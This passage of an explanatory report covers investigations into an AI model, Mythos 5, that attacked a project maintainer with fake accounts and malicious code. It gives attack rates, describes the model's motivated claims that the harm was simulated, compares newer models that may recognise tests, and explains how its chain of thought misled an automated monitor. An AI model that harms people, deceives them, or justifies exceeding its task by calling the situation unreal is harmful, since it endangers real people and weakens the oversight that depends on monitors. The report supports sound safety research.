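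In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation to find out which the model thought it was doing. Models on long tasks periodically replace their working history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it questions about the situation.

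With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, so the instruction did not always work. There were too few runs to estimate the attack rate precisely (95% interval: about 3% to 31%).

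It is hard to attribute one stable belief to a model that behaves this way, because its answers fit a belief that the maintainer was real, while its actions fit either a belief that he was not or indifference. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of the training. The wording of the question also mattered. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

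The researchers also listed 15 types of justification for calling the maintainer simulated that they considered invalid. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid justifications than any other model tested, including less capable models from Anthropic, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

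Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning. The one-sidedness is suggestive, but a learned habit of assuming a simulation would also produce one-sided errors. Also, depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the others, the models may have ignored the question or considered it without writing about it.

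### Whether newer models behave better or recognise tests

Anthropic and the Institute both ran simulations to compare Mythos 5 with other models. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or deceiving a person. The Institute counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic | Attempted delivery, Järviniemi and colleagues |
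|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The percentages measure different things, but Mythos 5 did worst in both studies, and the two later models did much better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the later models did better because training improved them or because they more often recognised when someone was evaluating them.

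Anthropic's best evidence that better training can reduce biased reasoning comes from comparing two versions of Mythos 5 trained from the same intermediate checkpoint. One received more training in situations where the right response was to respect a boundary or accept failure. Its average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic now thinks leaving out those training environments was a mistake.

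The Institute's evidence that models recognize tests comes from the models' written reasoning. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic's comparison does not fully answer this objection, because training on artificial situations with forbidden shortcuts could also teach a model what an alignment test looks like.

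Recognising that nobody in a simulation is real can also make a model behave worse than it would with real people. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Steering the models away from the idea of being tested, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with Opus 4.6, could help to settle the disagreement. If the harmful actions returned, test recognition would be the likelier explanation for the newer models' good results.

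### Who can check the diagnoses

Most of this evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the result. Anthropic investigated its own models, and the Institute investigated an incident that it says its own evaluation design partly enabled. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript from its own tests, so others can dispute its reading of the text, but they cannot inspect the model's activations or rerun it from the middle of the transcript.

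METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has more access. Its agreement with Anthropic covers the four incidents and initially runs for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. In July, Anthropic had also said the planned review would include running the relevant models. Its description of the agreement does not mention access to activations, which METR would need to check the claims about unspoken doubt.

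Such a review has led to useful disagreement before. For an earlier risk report, Anthropic gave METR unpublished evidence. METR endorsed the overall risk assessment but questioned some of the arguments and evidence.

Researchers at the Institute could read the models' full chains of thought, and a few researchers from the Institute and Anthropic could analyse unredacted transcripts of the Institute's incident. They are also sharing the transcripts with METR. But this access depends on cooperation. According to eWeek, Anthropic kept its latest Claude model out of the Institute's pre-release testing, although the Institute later included Mythos 5.1 in its simulations.

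Limited access also matters for legal accountability, because unreadable reasoning arguably makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for what an AI agent does. A court may need to know whether a developer ignored a warning, an operator gave unclear instructions, or the agent acted in a way nobody could have foreseen. The court can question a human employee, but an agent's written reasoning may be the closest thing to testimony, and the developer often controls it. If that reasoning is missing or misleading, an injured person may struggle to prove that the developer had any warning.

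This argument applies mainly where responsibility depends on what the developer or operator could have known. Investigators could establish that Anthropic's test environment was misconfigured without knowing anything about Mythos 5's beliefs. A law that made developers pay for harm regardless of fault would not require explaining the model's reasoning either.

Readable reasoning can mislead the people or systems that monitor it. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%. The research model's chain of thought instead helped detection, because the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it caused.

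Newer models may provide less of this evidence, because Lindsey's update suggests that the chains of thought of Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra reveal less than those of earlier models. Järviniemi and colleagues considered chains of thought crucial to understanding the Institute's incident. If Mythos 5 had written less, investigators might not have known that it had considered its actions wrong, and its motivated reasoning would have looked like carelessness.

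Resampling depends less on what a model writes. The experiments with Opus 4.7 would have shown that permission mattered even without any written reasoning, because the investigators could compare the model's actions with and without the notice. But an outsider needs access to the model to do this, and the model has to treat the edited situation as real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the Institute's simulated runs that its tool results were fabricated.
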